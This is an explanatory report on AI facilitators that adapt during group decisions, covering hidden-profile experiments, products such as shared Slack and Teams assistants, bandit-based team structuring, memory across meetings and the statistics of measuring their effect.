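# AI systems that learn from a group while it decides: designs, feedback loops, learned bias and oversight

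## What these systems do, and which failures of group decisions they address

Some AI systems take part in group decisions while people are still making them. The group may be a hiring panel, a project team in a workplace chat, a committee at a public hearing, or several thousand residents answering a consultation online. The software takes in what people write or say, estimates where individuals and the group stand, and acts on that estimate, for example by posting a summary or asking a question of someone who has been quiet. Then it takes in the next remarks, which its action has partly shaped. A live event is the bounded period in which this happens, such as one meeting or hearing.

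Nearly all the recent systems run on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to follow written instructions. Given a transcript and an instruction, an LLM can produce a summary, a question or a numerical rating of how the discussion is going, without being programmed for that particular kind of discussion.

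In 1993, Phillips and Phillips wrote that a facilitator's key functions, including observing and intervening, "cannot, of course, be carried out by computers". *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) quotes this line and reports an experiment in which an LLM attempted those functions in 70 live groups. The paper also gives cost as a reason for trying. Among 316 professional facilitators in the United States, the middle half charge between $1,500 and $3,000 a day, so most groups go without one.

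### The cycle of observing, estimating and intervening

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, built a system that intervenes in a group's text chat. Three people who had never met used the chat to choose one of three candidates for a faculty post. Every ten seconds the software checked for new messages. When it found one, an LLM scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be at that moment: a summary of the discussion, a nudge to a quiet member, or a devil's advocate message putting forward an option the group was neglecting. If the highest score was above 70, a second call to the model wrote the message. The software then checked the chat again, and if anyone had written in the meantime, it dropped the draft and started over from the newer conversation. Otherwise it sent the message, and any replies became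 part of the chat it read next.

The system's scores estimate the group's state from fairly crude signs. The summary score rose when members discussed several attributes in parallel or asked what they had already covered. The nudge score rose when a member had written nothing of substance while the others exchanged several messages, and the devil's advocate score rose when members agreed quickly with no objections. These signs are proxies that the system could measure immediately. The designers wanted the group to choose the correct candidate, but the system could not measure that because the model did not have the correct answer. The threshold of 70 was also a judgement. The researchers took it from the wording of their own scoring guide and checked in pilot conversations that the facilitator neither interrupted too much nor left silent members alone.

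Other designs run the same cycle with fewer decisions in it. The facilitator that Alsobay and colleagues tested posted every 90 seconds, and whenever someone addressed it, so the clock fixed most of its timing. Its content still depended on the group, because each request to the model contained the full timestamped transcript up to that point. (Whether responding to a transcript counts as learning depends on what one means by the word.)

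### How a group that has the right facts chooses wrongly

Designers choose these interventions to address the ways unaided groups fail. Researchers have studied these failures for decades, mostly with a test called the hidden profile, which Stasser and Titus introduced. The experimenter gives each member a different set of facts, and the group can identify the best option only if members share the facts that they alone hold.

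Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla must choose between two offices, A and B, and agree that every strength counts equally. All three know that B is cheap and near the station. Office A has three strengths, but each person knows only one of them. Ana knows it has room to expand, Ben knows the landlord is reliable, and Carla knows it is ready to move into. Each therefore knows of two strengths for B and one for A, so if they voted before any discussion, all three would choose B. If they first shared what they knew, they would count three strengths for A and two for B, and see that A is the better choice.

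What happens in between depends on how many members say what they know. Nobody learns anything from her own disclosure, so those who speak and those who stay silent end up with different counts:

| Members who disclose | Count for a member who disclosed | Count for a member who stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| None | (nobody) | B leads 2 to 1 |
| One | B leads 2 to 1 | Tie, 2 to 2 |
| Two | Tie, 2 to 2 | A leads 3 to 2 |
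| Three | A leads 3 to 2 | (nobody) |

If Ana and Ben disclose and Carla does not, the discussion contains two strengths for each office. Ana and Ben see a tie, and since both came in preferring B, they have little reason to change their minds. Only Carla can see that A is better, and she has not spoken. So a group that pools only part of its information can share two or three times as much as before and still pick B.

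The experiments use larger versions of the same problem. In the hiring task, each member saw four public and two private attributes per candidate. The group together held ten per candidate, and each member's set favored a different candidate. Alsobay and colleagues asked groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The best city had six more positive facts than negative ones and the runner-up had two more, but the runner-up looked best on the facts each member had.

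Unaided groups do badly at pooling what their members know. Córdova and colleagues found that all three members chose the correct candidate in 15 of the 46 unaided groups in the hiring experiment, about a third. On average, these groups brought up 1.7 of that candidate's six privately held attributes.

One reason is that members repeat what everyone already knows. This is partly due to chance. Suppose each member mentions each fact she knows with probability 0.4, independently of the others. The probability that all three members leave out a fact they all know is 0.6³, or about 0.22, so it comes up 78% of the time. A fact known to one member comes up 40% of the time, and all three of office A's strengths come up together only 6% of the time (0.4³). Real groups probably do worse, because people do not pick facts at random. Alsobay and colleagues cite evidence that members prefer to share facts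 supporting the option they already like. Ana, who came in favouring B, is more likely to mention the station than the room to expand.

Unequal participation is a separate problem. A few members do most of the talking, and the group doesn't learn what the quiet ones know. Some hold back because others seem to be doing the work, which psychologists call social loafing. Others are nervous about speaking up, especially with a fact that goes against the group's mood. One silent member makes little difference in most conversations, but in a hidden profile she may hold the fact that settles the decision, as Carla does.

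Groups also agree too early. Ana, Ben and Carla would discover in the first minute that they all lean towards B, and stopping there would feel natural. But they all rely on the same two facts, so their agreement is weaker evidence for B than three independent judgements would be.

The pattern also occurs outside laboratories. Córdova and colleagues cite the 9/11 Commission's finding that several American agencies each had clues to the plot, and that a culture of restricting information prevented any of them from putting the clues together.

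The three interventions in the hiring experiment correspond fairly directly to these problems. The nudge is meant to counter unequal participation, the devil's advocate early agreement, and the summary overload. With ten attributes for each of three candidates, members lose track of what has been mentioned, which Córdova and colleagues list among the reasons discussion returns to what everyone already knows.

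Gains on hidden-profile tasks may not carry over to ordinary decisions, because the experimenter has arranged for first impressions to mislead. In many ordinary decisions, the facts everyone knows point to the right choice, and repeating them does no great harm. The task also isolates disclosure, but groups can fail later, when they have to combine the facts they have shared. This may be why trials of facilitation disagree. Facilitation raised the share of correct decisions in the hiring task, but in the city task people shared more and chose no better.

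### Four roles an AI system can take

Systems that run the cycle differ in what they are allowed to do to the group, and four roles cover most of them.

- A facilitator manages the discussion by summarising, prompting or questioning, and has no vote. In a hiring panel's chat it might write: "Carla, we have not heard what you know about candidate A."
- A relay agent carries points from one subgroup's conversation into another's. When sixty residents discuss a bus route in twelve online rooms of five, an agent in one room might report that people elsewhere are worried about the last bus at night, and ask what this room thinks. (Its makers call it a surrogate agent.)
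- A planner changes who interacts with whom, or who receives what, to reach a goal set for the group. It may never say a word. At a workshop it might reseat people between rounds so that those who hold different facts meet; Alsobay and colleagues mention earlier work in which a neural network rewired the connections among people in order to promote cooperation.
- An AI member takes part in the exchange as one participant among others. On a budget committee it would argue for its own ranking of the projects and answer objections to it.

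Facilitators and AI members are harder to tell apart than they seem. Alsobay and colleagues separate process interventions, such as keeping time or inviting someone to speak, from content interventions, in which the facilitator contributes a judgement or advocates an option. They instructed their own facilitator to make sure everyone was heard and to keep a running score of pros and cons. Inviting people to speak is plainly a process intervention, but keeping score is less clearly one, since someone has to decide what counts as a pro. A devil's advocate message goes further towards content, because it names an alternative and gives the group a reason to consider it, even when the model that generates it has no estimate of which option is best.

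Two neighbouring kinds of system fall outside the subject. In one, AI agents deliberate among themselves and people receive the result. Adobe Research's *TeamFusion* (2026) is a borderline case. It builds a proxy agent for each team member from that person's stated preferences, role and style. The proxies take turns in a structured discussion, and another agent turns the discussion into a draft that the team can edit before deciding. Nine professional designers rated more than 75% of the proxies' comments as representative of their own reasoning, which is a respectable result for an experimental system. But because the proxies hold the discussion, team members cannot change one another's minds during it.

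The other related kind of system is an assistant that serves one user. *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) describes ArgsBase, in which a moderator agent manages turns, two AI deliberators argue, and a further agent lists agreements and open questions as the talk proceeds. This resembles a meeting, but only one participant is human, so there is no human group to influence. By contrast, the Meetings plugin in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* takes notes on a meeting of several people, but it works for the person who installed it, who can keep the summary private or share it.

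This report covers systems that respond to a deliberation shared by several people and can change its course, including systems that message each person privately. In one version of the hiring experiment, for example, each member had a facilitator whose messages nobody else could see, but all the facilitators read the common chat and acted on it while the group was deciding.

### What is in use now

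Shared assistants in workplace chat are the clearest commercial case. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) announced one for Slack in June 2026, and Anthropic still labels it a public beta. A single instance of Claude, Anthropic's LLM, serves everyone in a channel, and anyone there can see its work and pick up where a colleague left off. Fortune (2026) contrasted it with Slack's own Slackbot, which remains a private assistant to each user. Anthropic sells the product mainly for work such as writing code and tracking down metrics, but it is relevant to group decisions because teams make them in the same channels.

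Claude Tag runs a version of the cycle. It originally used a small classifier to decide, from each new message alone, whether to respond. Since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026), the model has used the context of the whole channel, its memory and any standing instructions to choose one of four moves: reply briefly, open a thread and start longer work, add the message to work already under way, or stay silent. In the company's example, which is close to a two-person hidden profile, one engineer has a theory about a bug and another has the evidence for it. Neither has asked for help, and the assistant puts the two together. Anthropic reports that the change made Claude roughly 30% better at determining when to respond, but does not state what the percentage measures. The company's criteria for these choices are how useful a comment is,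 how confident the model is, and whether some person is better placed to answer. These are sensible criteria for avoiding unwelcome interruptions, but they do not include whether the channel is agreeing too early.

According to Anthropic, Claude keeps notes by channel rather than by person, although they can include who is responsible for what. People can ask it to remember something, and it also saves facts unprompted, including decisions the channel has made. Anyone in a channel can read and correct that channel's notes by asking Claude. A second set of notes covers the whole workspace. Claude can add to it from any public channel and reads it in every channel, including private ones, so a convention recorded while one team was working can affect the replies another team gets. An Owner, the customer's senior administrator, can view, edit or delete all of these files. Anthropic's *Data lifecycle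 and deletion* adds that the company keeps a record of Claude Tag's work on its own side, separate from the messages in Slack.

OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) described a consumer pilot in which a user could invite up to twenty others to a conversation by sharing a link, for purposes such as choosing a restaurant or settling a friendly debate. ChatGPT followed the conversation to decide when to respond, and users could set instructions for each group. It did not draw on anyone's personal memory or create new memories from the chats, so it could adapt within a conversation but carried nothing into the next. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* announced that nobody could create or join a group chat from 9 July 2026 and that existing ones would become read-only. OpenAI still offers teams workspace agents, introduced in April 2026, which colleagues can share inside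 ChatGPT or add to Slack channels. OpenAI says that these agents have memory and that a team can guide and correct them in conversation.

Meeting facilitators do less than their name suggests. According to Microsoft, the Facilitator agent in Teams writes notes that everyone can see and edit during the meeting, summarises decisions and open questions, runs a timer against the agenda and ticks off topics once discussion of them has begun. If people keep mentioning someone who is absent, it tags that person in the meeting chat. It adapts to the agenda, the clock and the transcript. Microsoft does not list features for measuring who dominates or inviting quiet members to speak, and it describes no memory that carries over between meetings. It also says that customers cannot customise Facilitator and that no Teams agent uses their data to train the model. Channel Agent, a companion product in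 preview, belongs to one channel and does accumulate material, since a team can add documents and project meetings to its knowledge base.

The same guidance from Microsoft leaves unclear whether Facilitator uses the meeting chat. It says that Facilitator doesn't draw on chat, but then advises people to report finished tasks there so that Facilitator will know about them. It also warns that unless a meeting room has voice recognition switched on, Teams attributes everything people say there to the room instead of the individual speakers. A facilitator working from that transcript could not tell whether one person in the room had done all the talking.

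## What "learning in real time" can mean

When Anthropic launched Claude Tag, its shared assistant for Slack, it told customers that Claude "learns over time", meaning that the assistant builds up context about a team's work as it follows a channel. In the announcement, Anthropic did not mention any change to the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. People also use "learning" for a program that shifts towards whatever worked in the last few rounds, and for a neural network trained months before the group meets. These systems store different information, and some are much easier to reset than others.

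Researchers mostly classify real-time learning by when it happens. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) separates "intra-test-time" adaptation, which happens during a task, from "inter-test-time" learning, which happens between tasks. (Test time is when a trained model is in use.) *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same terms. For group decisions, the natural unit is the live event. Within-event adaptation is a change in the system's behaviour caused by what happened earlier in the same event. Across-event learning is a change in the system's parameters, prompts or stored memory that is based on records of past events and affects later ones.

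Timing alone leaves out what the system stores and whether anyone can remove it, so it helps to split the cases further:

| What people call learning | What the system stores | What changes | How fast | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed model reacts to the conversation | The transcript so far | The next message | Seconds | Yes, by starting again with an empty transcript |
| The system updates its estimates during the event | A running record of how each option has done | The chance of choosing each option next | After each result | Yes, by resetting the record |
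| Designers train a policy beforehand and then freeze it | Parameters fitted to simulated or recorded groups | Nothing during the event | Before the event | Only by retraining or restoring an older version |
| The system or its makers change it between events | Notes, rewritten prompts or new parameters | Behaviour in later events | From one event to the next | Sometimes, if people can find the change and its source |

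### A fixed model that reacts to the conversation

For the facilitator in the hiring experiment, Córdova and colleagues used one model, GPT-5, with the same threshold of 70 for every group. It adapted only because the chat it was reading kept changing. Researchers call this in-context learning, in which the material in a model's input changes its behaviour while its parameters stay the same.

A system learns in this way if a fresh copy of the same model, given the same instructions and the transcript of the first ten minutes, would respond as the original would, apart from the randomness in how LLMs pick words. The two respond alike because the original had nothing else to go on. This also makes such systems fairly easy to examine afterwards, since anyone who has the transcript, the prompts and the model version can rerun any moment of the meeting.

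Taking something back during the event is harder. Anthropic explains that in Claude Tag, deleting a Slack reply does not remove it from what Claude has already read, and editing a message gives Claude both the old and new wording. Someone who wants to withdraw a remark has to say so in a new reply. Microsoft (2026) has announced that its Teams Facilitator will post unprompted answers in the meeting chat, and that users can stop this by removing Facilitator from the meeting. By then, however, members have already read the earlier messages and may have changed their minds because of them.

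### Bandits, which shift towards what has worked

A multi-armed bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among options whose rewards are unknown in advance. The name comes from slot machines, and each option is called an "arm". The algorithm tries the options, records the reward from each and shifts towards those with higher rewards. It also has to keep trying the others occasionally, because one poor result may have been bad luck.

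Thompson sampling is one way of striking this balance. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, describe it as a method for sequential decisions that must trade immediate performance against information useful later. When each result is a success or a failure, the method needs only two numbers per option, *a* and *b*, which both start at 1:

- After a success, add 1 to *a*. After a failure, add 1 to *b*.
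- For each option, draw a random number from the Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that shows how plausible each possible success rate is.
- Choose the option with the highest draw.

Suppose a facilitator can either question a quiet member or post a summary, and either action counts as a success if a new fact appears in the next few messages. Questions have succeeded three times and failed once, which gives Beta(4, 2), and summaries have succeeded once and failed twice, which gives Beta(2, 3). The draw for questions will be higher 83% of the time, so the system will usually ask a question. If the next question fails, the distribution for questions becomes Beta(4, 3) and the chance of choosing a question falls to 74%, while the model that writes the messages stays the same.

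This form of the method assumes that each option's success rate stays constant. That is doubtful in a conversation, where a third question to the same quiet person may annoy her. Some bandit algorithms allow for changing success rates by giving less weight to old evidence, but a single meeting supplies little evidence to begin with.

### DreamTeam

The best-known attempt to run bandits on a working team predates LLM facilitators. Zhou, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *In Search of the Dream Team*, started from the view in organisational research that no team structure suits everyone, and built a Slack bot, DreamTeam, that searched for a suitable structure for each team. It covered five aspects of how a team works, with a separate bandit for each:

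- hierarchy: none, an elected leader, or majority vote
- tone: no rule, professional, or informal
- decision-making: no rule, or one of four norms such as "rapid" or "divergent"
- turn-taking: no rule, strict turns, or equal amounts of posting
- feedback: no rule, encouraging, or critical

This makes 3 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 405 possible structures. After each round, the bot read the team's score in the channel, updated the bandits and posted any new rules, such as an instruction to vote on each answer and respect the majority.

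Five independent bandits change too much at once. Before they have learned anything, each picks among its arms at random, so on average three or four of the five rules would change every round. Zhou and colleagues therefore added limits on timing. If a bandit is using arm *c* and has probability θᵢ of switching to another arm *i*, one limit reduces that probability to δθᵢ, where δ is between 0 and 1, and adds the difference to the probability of keeping *c*. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the third arm in use and δ = 0.25, the new probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Research suggests that teams accept changes to hierarchy only early on, so for hierarchy δ = 1/(1 + e^(t − T/2)), where *t* is the current round and *T* is the total number of rounds. With ten rounds, δ falls from 0.98 in round one to 0.02 in round nine. Another limit capped the expected number of changes across all five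 bandits and was loosest at the midpoint.

The researchers recruited 135 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play a cooperative version of the word game Codenames in teams of three for ten scored rounds. Teams in the control arm received no structure. In other conditions, the team chose its own rules from the full list, one member acting as manager chose them from that list, bandits chose them without the timing limits, or DreamTeam chose them.

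| Who chose the structure | Average score per round |
|---|---|
| Nobody (control) | 4.8 |
| The team together | 4.5 |
| A manager | 4.5 |
| Bandits without timing limits | 4.7 |
| DreamTeam | 6.6 |

DreamTeam's teams scored 38% higher than the control teams and 46% higher than the teams with managers, and no other pair of conditions differed significantly. The paper gives the total number of teams as 35 in one place and 45 in another, but 135 workers in teams of three make 45 teams, and its discussion of the final structures refers to nine DreamTeam teams.

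Pacing seems to have mattered a great deal. Teams under the unlimited bandits ignored the bot's suggestions more than a third of the time, and the best of these teams had stopped following it. When the bot told one team to elect a leader, a member asked who wanted the job, nobody replied and the game went on. DreamTeam's teams followed the suggestions throughout. Managers tried only about two structures with their teams on average.

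It is less clear that learning produced the gain. The experiment did not test randomly chosen rules delivered at DreamTeam's pace, so it cannot separate the benefit of the bandits' choices from that of getting a few well-spaced instructions. The average DreamTeam team saw between eight and nine of the 405 structures, and a bandit with three arms had time to try each about three times. Zhou and colleagues report that no two DreamTeam teams finished with the same structure, which they read as support for the view that different teams need different structures. But if nine teams each picked one of the 405 at random, they would have a 91% chance of all picking different ones. The paper's finer analysis is more informative. Most teams settled on encouraging feedback and none on critical feedback, while the hierarchy settings they ended with were spread across all three options.

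Interest in the approach continues. *A Linear Matching Bandit Approach to Online Multi-Human Multi-Robot Teaming* (2026) applies bandits to teams of people and robots.

### Policies trained in advance

A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action. Designers can train one on thousands of simulated or recorded groups, then use it live with its parameters frozen, so that they don't change during a meeting. The planners that rearrange who talks to whom usually work this way. Such a system may still appear to participants to be learning about them, because it does different things for different groups.

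A frozen policy with a mistaken rule applies it to every group until someone retrains it, whereas if DreamTeam's bandits drew the wrong conclusion about one team, the error affected only that team and resetting the record would have removed it. However, people can test a frozen policy before releasing it and be confident that groups are using the version they tested.

Designers can also combine the approaches. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) trains a model beforehand to get better at improving itself once it is in use. Zhou and colleagues suggest that DreamTeam could similarly learn from past teams which structures to try first with a new team.

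### Systems that change between events

*EvoTest* (2025) shows how much a system can change without changing its parameters. An AI agent attempts a task, and a second agent reads the full record of the attempt and rewrites the first agent's prompt, memory, numerical settings and routines for using tools. The first agent tries again with the new configuration. The method relies on repeated attempts at the same task, which groups seldom get in meetings because next week's budget question will be different.

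Memory is the more common route in products. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* describes a typical design, Mem0, which extracts important facts from recent dialogue, then adds each one to the long-term store, merges it with an existing entry or deletes an entry that the new fact contradicts. The store is ordinary text that someone could in principle read and correct, whereas a change in parameters is spread over a very large number of values that nobody can read.

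Microsoft plans to move Facilitator in this direction. Microsoft (2026) has told administrators that from January 2027 Teams will generate "meeting memory" files that Facilitator and the Copilot assistant can use. Administrators will control whether Teams creates the files and how long it keeps them, but users will not be able to open them directly.

### A note about one member

Suppose Carla says little in Tuesday's meeting, and the shared assistant saves a note that she usually goes along with Ben. When the team meets again on Thursday, the assistant reads the note and doesn't ask Carla for her view, because it expects her to agree with Ben.

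This is across-event learning, even though the model's parameters are the same as on Tuesday and on Thursday it simply reads some text and responds, as it does with any transcript. Tuesday's event changed the stored memory, and the memory changed Thursday's behaviour. A fresh copy with only Thursday's transcript might well have asked Carla, so the system fails the test for a fixed model that reacts to the conversation.

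*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* describes the reverse case, a method by Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) in which a model that is unsure about a problem writes itself one training example, adjusts its parameters, answers and then resets the parameters. This alters the model more deeply than any note does, but nothing carries over to the next task. The boundary depends on whether the change persists after the event.

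Software does not necessarily follow that boundary. According to Anthropic, Claude Tag's running session for a channel carries context from one request to the next, and Claude replaces it after about an hour without activity. If Carla's second meeting began twenty minutes after the first, the assistant could keep its impression of her without saving a note. During a single two-week online consultation, however, Claude may replace the session several times, leaving only the notes and the channel's history to connect one part to another.

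Removing both the note and the conversation it came from takes two separate actions. According to Anthropic, Carla can ask Claude to list the channel's notes and forget this one, but she has to think of doing so herself, because Claude keeps no separate page on each member. The transcript of Tuesday's conversation also remains, and Claude can read past sessions when someone asks it to look back. Anthropic offers no way to delete a single thread's transcript. An Owner on the Enterprise plan can set a policy that deletes inactive sessions after 30 days or more, but this doesn't delete memory. Copies may also stay in backups for a time.

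Other products also store what they derive from a record separately from the record itself. ChatGPT keeps memories for individual users, and OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat does not erase the memories made from it. In Teams, the planned memory files can outlast the transcript. Microsoft's product roadmap (2026) presents this as a benefit, since Copilot can still answer questions about a meeting after its transcript has expired. If one of those files contained the note about Carla, she could not open the file to check. Deleting a record or a memory in any of these products would not change what the team decided on Thursday.

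### Why one meeting says little about what works

A system that adapts during a meeting has very little to learn from. The outcome that matters, whether the group decided well, is known only after the meeting, and often not for months, if ever.

Even if a system found out immediately and with certainty whether a group had decided correctly, it would learn little, because each meeting provides only one such result. In the hiring experiment, 32.6% of unaided groups decided correctly, against 56.5% of groups with a facilitator, which is a large improvement by the standards of this field. Suppose a system starts out thinking it equally likely that its facilitation works this well or does nothing. One correct decision raises the probability that the facilitation works from 50% to 63%, and one incorrect decision lowers it to 39%, so neither is a sound basis for changing how the system behaves.

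Statisticians have a standard formula for how many groups would be enough. The usual requirements are a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For two success rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the version in NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian veterinary research institute, gives the number of groups per condition as

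n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.326 and p₂ = 0.565, the terms in the bracket are 1.38 and 0.57. The square of their sum is about 3.81, and dividing by 0.239² gives 66.7, so each condition needs 67 groups. The experiment had 46 per condition. By the same formula, that gives roughly a 64% chance of detecting an effect of this size when comparing one kind of facilitation with none.

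A team that met weekly, with the facilitator present at every other meeting, would need more than two and a half years to reach 134 decisions. Detecting smaller effects would take far longer. *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from the Cambridge research unit MRC CBU, lists a requirement of 358 groups per condition for an improvement from 30% to 40%.

A company with thousands of customers could collect that many decisions quickly. It would still need to find out which decisions were good, keep a control arm, and leave the system unchanged during the count, because an assistant that rewrites its own prompt after every meeting would be different for each of the 67 groups.

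DreamTeam avoided all these problems through its choice of task. Each session had ten scored rounds of four clues each, so a team received feedback 40 times in an hour or two, and that feedback always measured what the researchers cared about. They had tried tasks such as writing advertisements and headlines, but wanted faster and more robust feedback than an online audience could give. When results can't be measured or take a long time to appear, they suggest using feedback from team members or other teams instead.

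### What a system can measure during the meeting

That suggestion amounts to using a proxy, as the hiring facilitator did when it scored signs such as quick agreement. Any system that adapts within an ordinary meeting has to rely on one, whether its designers wrote it into a formula or left it implicit in a prompt. Four are common, and a group can do well on each of them and still decide badly. (Chasing a proxy can also do harm of its own, which is a matter of feedback loops.)

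**Share of talk** is the easiest to compute because it only requires counting words. But in the hiring experiment, Córdova and colleagues found similar inequality in word counts with and without facilitation, while the rate of correct decisions differed by 24 percentage points. A bandit rewarded for equal participation would have received similar rewards in both conditions. In the office example, Carla needs only one sentence to say that office A is ready to move into, but she could talk about the station for a third of the meeting without mentioning this.

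To measure **similarity of messages**, software converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and computes the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is close to 1 when the texts resemble each other. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) used this as its core measure in a test of three LLMs that drafted compromise proposals for groups and revised them after feedback. ChatGPT 4.0's proposals were closest to participants' opinions and needed the fewest revisions before agreement. The groups discussed subjects with no established correct answer, such as climate action and education, so the comparison can't show whether closer proposals were better. The measure can mislead in a hidden profile, because messages are most alike when everyone is repeating the facts they all know, and the remark that would change the decision is likely to score as dissimilar.

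**Expressed agreement** rose along with accuracy in the hiring experiment. Groups with either kind of facilitator sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate than unaided groups did. Some of that link comes from the scoring, though, because a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, which required them to agree. Consensus is the degree to which members' final positions agree, whether on the right option or the wrong one. Ana, Ben and Carla would have scored perfectly on it in the first minute, when all three preferred office B.

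**Satisfaction** is easy to measure because a system can ask people about it. Members of the hiring groups rated the shared facilitator above the private one on seven of eight questions, yet 26 of 46 groups chose the correct candidate with each version. Facilitated and unaided groups also gave similar answers about how well the discussion had flowed and whether members had pooled their information, although one set of groups had made much better decisions, so members apparently could not tell how well their group had done. People may also dislike a rule that helps them. Some of DreamTeam's teams mocked the instruction to be encouraging with exaggerated praise, but other members began contributing more after it appeared, and most of the teams ended up with that rule.

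## Facilitators that choose when and how to speak

A facilitator in a live discussion has to decide after nearly every message whether to speak. Two recent experiments handled this choice differently. The facilitator in the hiring task spoke only when one of its scores was high enough, while the one in the city task spoke mostly on a timer. Groups decided better with the score-based facilitator than with none, but no better with the timed one. The experiments differed in so many other ways that timing may have had little to do with these results.

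### The loop in the hiring experiment

In pseudocode, the cycle that Córdova and colleagues built into the hiring facilitator looks like this:

```
every 10 seconds:
    if no member has written since the last check: do nothing

    otherwise:
    (1) read the transcript
        scores = evaluate(transcript)    # summary, nudge, devil's advocate
        choice = the intervention with the highest score
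        if scores[choice] is 70 or lower: stay silent and stop

        draft = write(choice, transcript)
        if a member has written in the meantime:
            discard the draft and return to (1)
        otherwise: post the draft
```

The `evaluate` and `write` steps use separate prompts. In the evaluation prompt, a score of 80 to 100 means a strong need for the intervention, 60 to 70 a moderate need, 40 to 50 neutral, and 10 to 30 that the intervention would do harm. No band covers 71 to 79, so a threshold of 70 mostly lets through interventions that the model rates as a strong need. The prompt also requires the model to lower a score if the facilitator has made the same kind of intervention in the last five messages or so, or if the discussion has just started.

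In the shared version, the writing prompt lists which attributes each member holds privately, though not the ratings. The transcript lacks this information, which helps the model direct a question about mentorship and teaching, for example, to the member who can answer it. A facilitator on a real hiring panel would seldom have such a list.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are the panel, with ratings taken from the actual task. All three can see that candidate A is exceptional in citations and candidate B in publications. Ana alone knows that B is exceptional in funding and interdisciplinary work. Ben alone knows that A is exceptional in collaborations, and Carla alone knows that A is exceptional in mentorship and teaching. That makes four exceptional ratings for A and three for B. (Candidate C also has three and plays no part here.) With invented scores, the loop might run like this:

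| Time | New in the chat | Summary | Nudge | Devil's advocate | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:40 | Greetings, and Ana proposes B | 15 | 25 | 20 | Stays silent |
| 1:50 | Eight messages between Ana and Ben about B's publications and funding, none from Carla | 40 | 85 | 60 | Drafts a nudge to Carla, then discards it because she has just written |
| 2:00 | Carla's message, which mentions A's citations and teaching | 45 | 30 | 50 | Stays silent |
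| 2:40 | Ana adds B's interdisciplinary work, and the others say B is fine | 60 | 20 | 88 | Posts a case for A and asks what else people know about A |
| 3:30 | Ben mentions A's collaborations and Carla A's mentorship | 83 | 15 | 25 | Posts a summary with four exceptional ratings for A and three for B |

Without the check before posting, the software would have asked Carla to contribute just after she had done so. The last row matters more for the decision. The prompt's summary template lists how many exceptional ratings each candidate has, and the task instructions told members that the correct candidate was the one with the most. The facilitator did not have the answer, but its summaries applied that rule to whatever members had put in the chat. Real panels have no such rule and argue about whether teaching should count as much as funding.

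### What changed in 138 groups

Córdova and colleagues recruited 414 people online and randomly assigned them, in groups of three strangers, to have no facilitator, a private facilitator for each member, or a facilitator that posted to the whole group. Groups talked for at least five minutes, and then each person voted alone. Each member earned a $1.50 bonus if all three voted for the best candidate, and the researchers counted only those groups as correct.

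| | No facilitator | Private | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct groups | 15 of 46 | 26 of 46 | 26 of 46 |
| Private facts disclosed about the best candidate, out of six | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Unanimous groups, right or wrong | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

The odds of a correct decision were 15 to 31 without a facilitator and 26 to 20 with either version, an odds ratio of 2.69 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28). The data are therefore compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a very large one. The exact tie between the private and shared versions is weak evidence that they work equally well, because with 46 groups in each, it is also compatible with a true difference of 20 percentage points in either direction.

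The numbers of unanimous groups follow from the paper's odds ratios for unanimous voting, 4.11 for the private version and 4.75 for the shared one. Facilitation left far fewer groups split, but the share of unanimous groups that chose the right candidate hardly changed. Slightly more groups were unanimously wrong with facilitation, 11 and 12 in the two versions compared with 8 without it.

The facilitator probably did more than press people to agree. Compared with no facilitator, the private version produced 14 more unanimous groups and 11 more correct ones, so most of the extra agreement was on the right candidate. It is less clear how many people changed their minds. If two members of every split group without a facilitator had voted for the best candidate, the groups without a facilitator would have cast 91 of their 138 votes correctly. With either type of facilitator, the number of correct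 votes was between 78 and 96. The counts of unanimous groups therefore cannot show whether a panel that decides by majority would have gained anything from a facilitator.

Better sharing of information explains only a small part of the improvement. Groups with the shared facilitator disclosed significantly more information than groups with no facilitator (p = 0.014, preregistered one-sided test), but groups with the private version did not. Even with the shared facilitator, participants left most of the six private facts about the best candidate out of the discussion.

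An exploratory analysis in the paper makes this more precise. For each group, the researchers counted how many members had seen enough, on their own sheets and in the chat, to work out that candidate A had the most exceptional ratings:

| Members who could work it out | Correct without a facilitator | Correct with either facilitator |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 6 of 28 | 25 of 56 |
| Two or three | 9 of 18 | 27 of 36 |

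Facilitated groups did better at both levels of information. If the unaided groups had learned as much as groups with the shared facilitator, but had kept their own success rate at each level, about 36% of them would have been correct instead of 33%. The rest of the 24-point gain must come from something else, such as how groups used the facts they had. This estimate is rough because some of the cells are very small, but it fits the differences in the groups' messages. Groups with the shared facilitator sent 54% more messages about how to reach the decision, such as asking which candidate to settle on, and 35% fewer vague remarks about a candidate's strengths.

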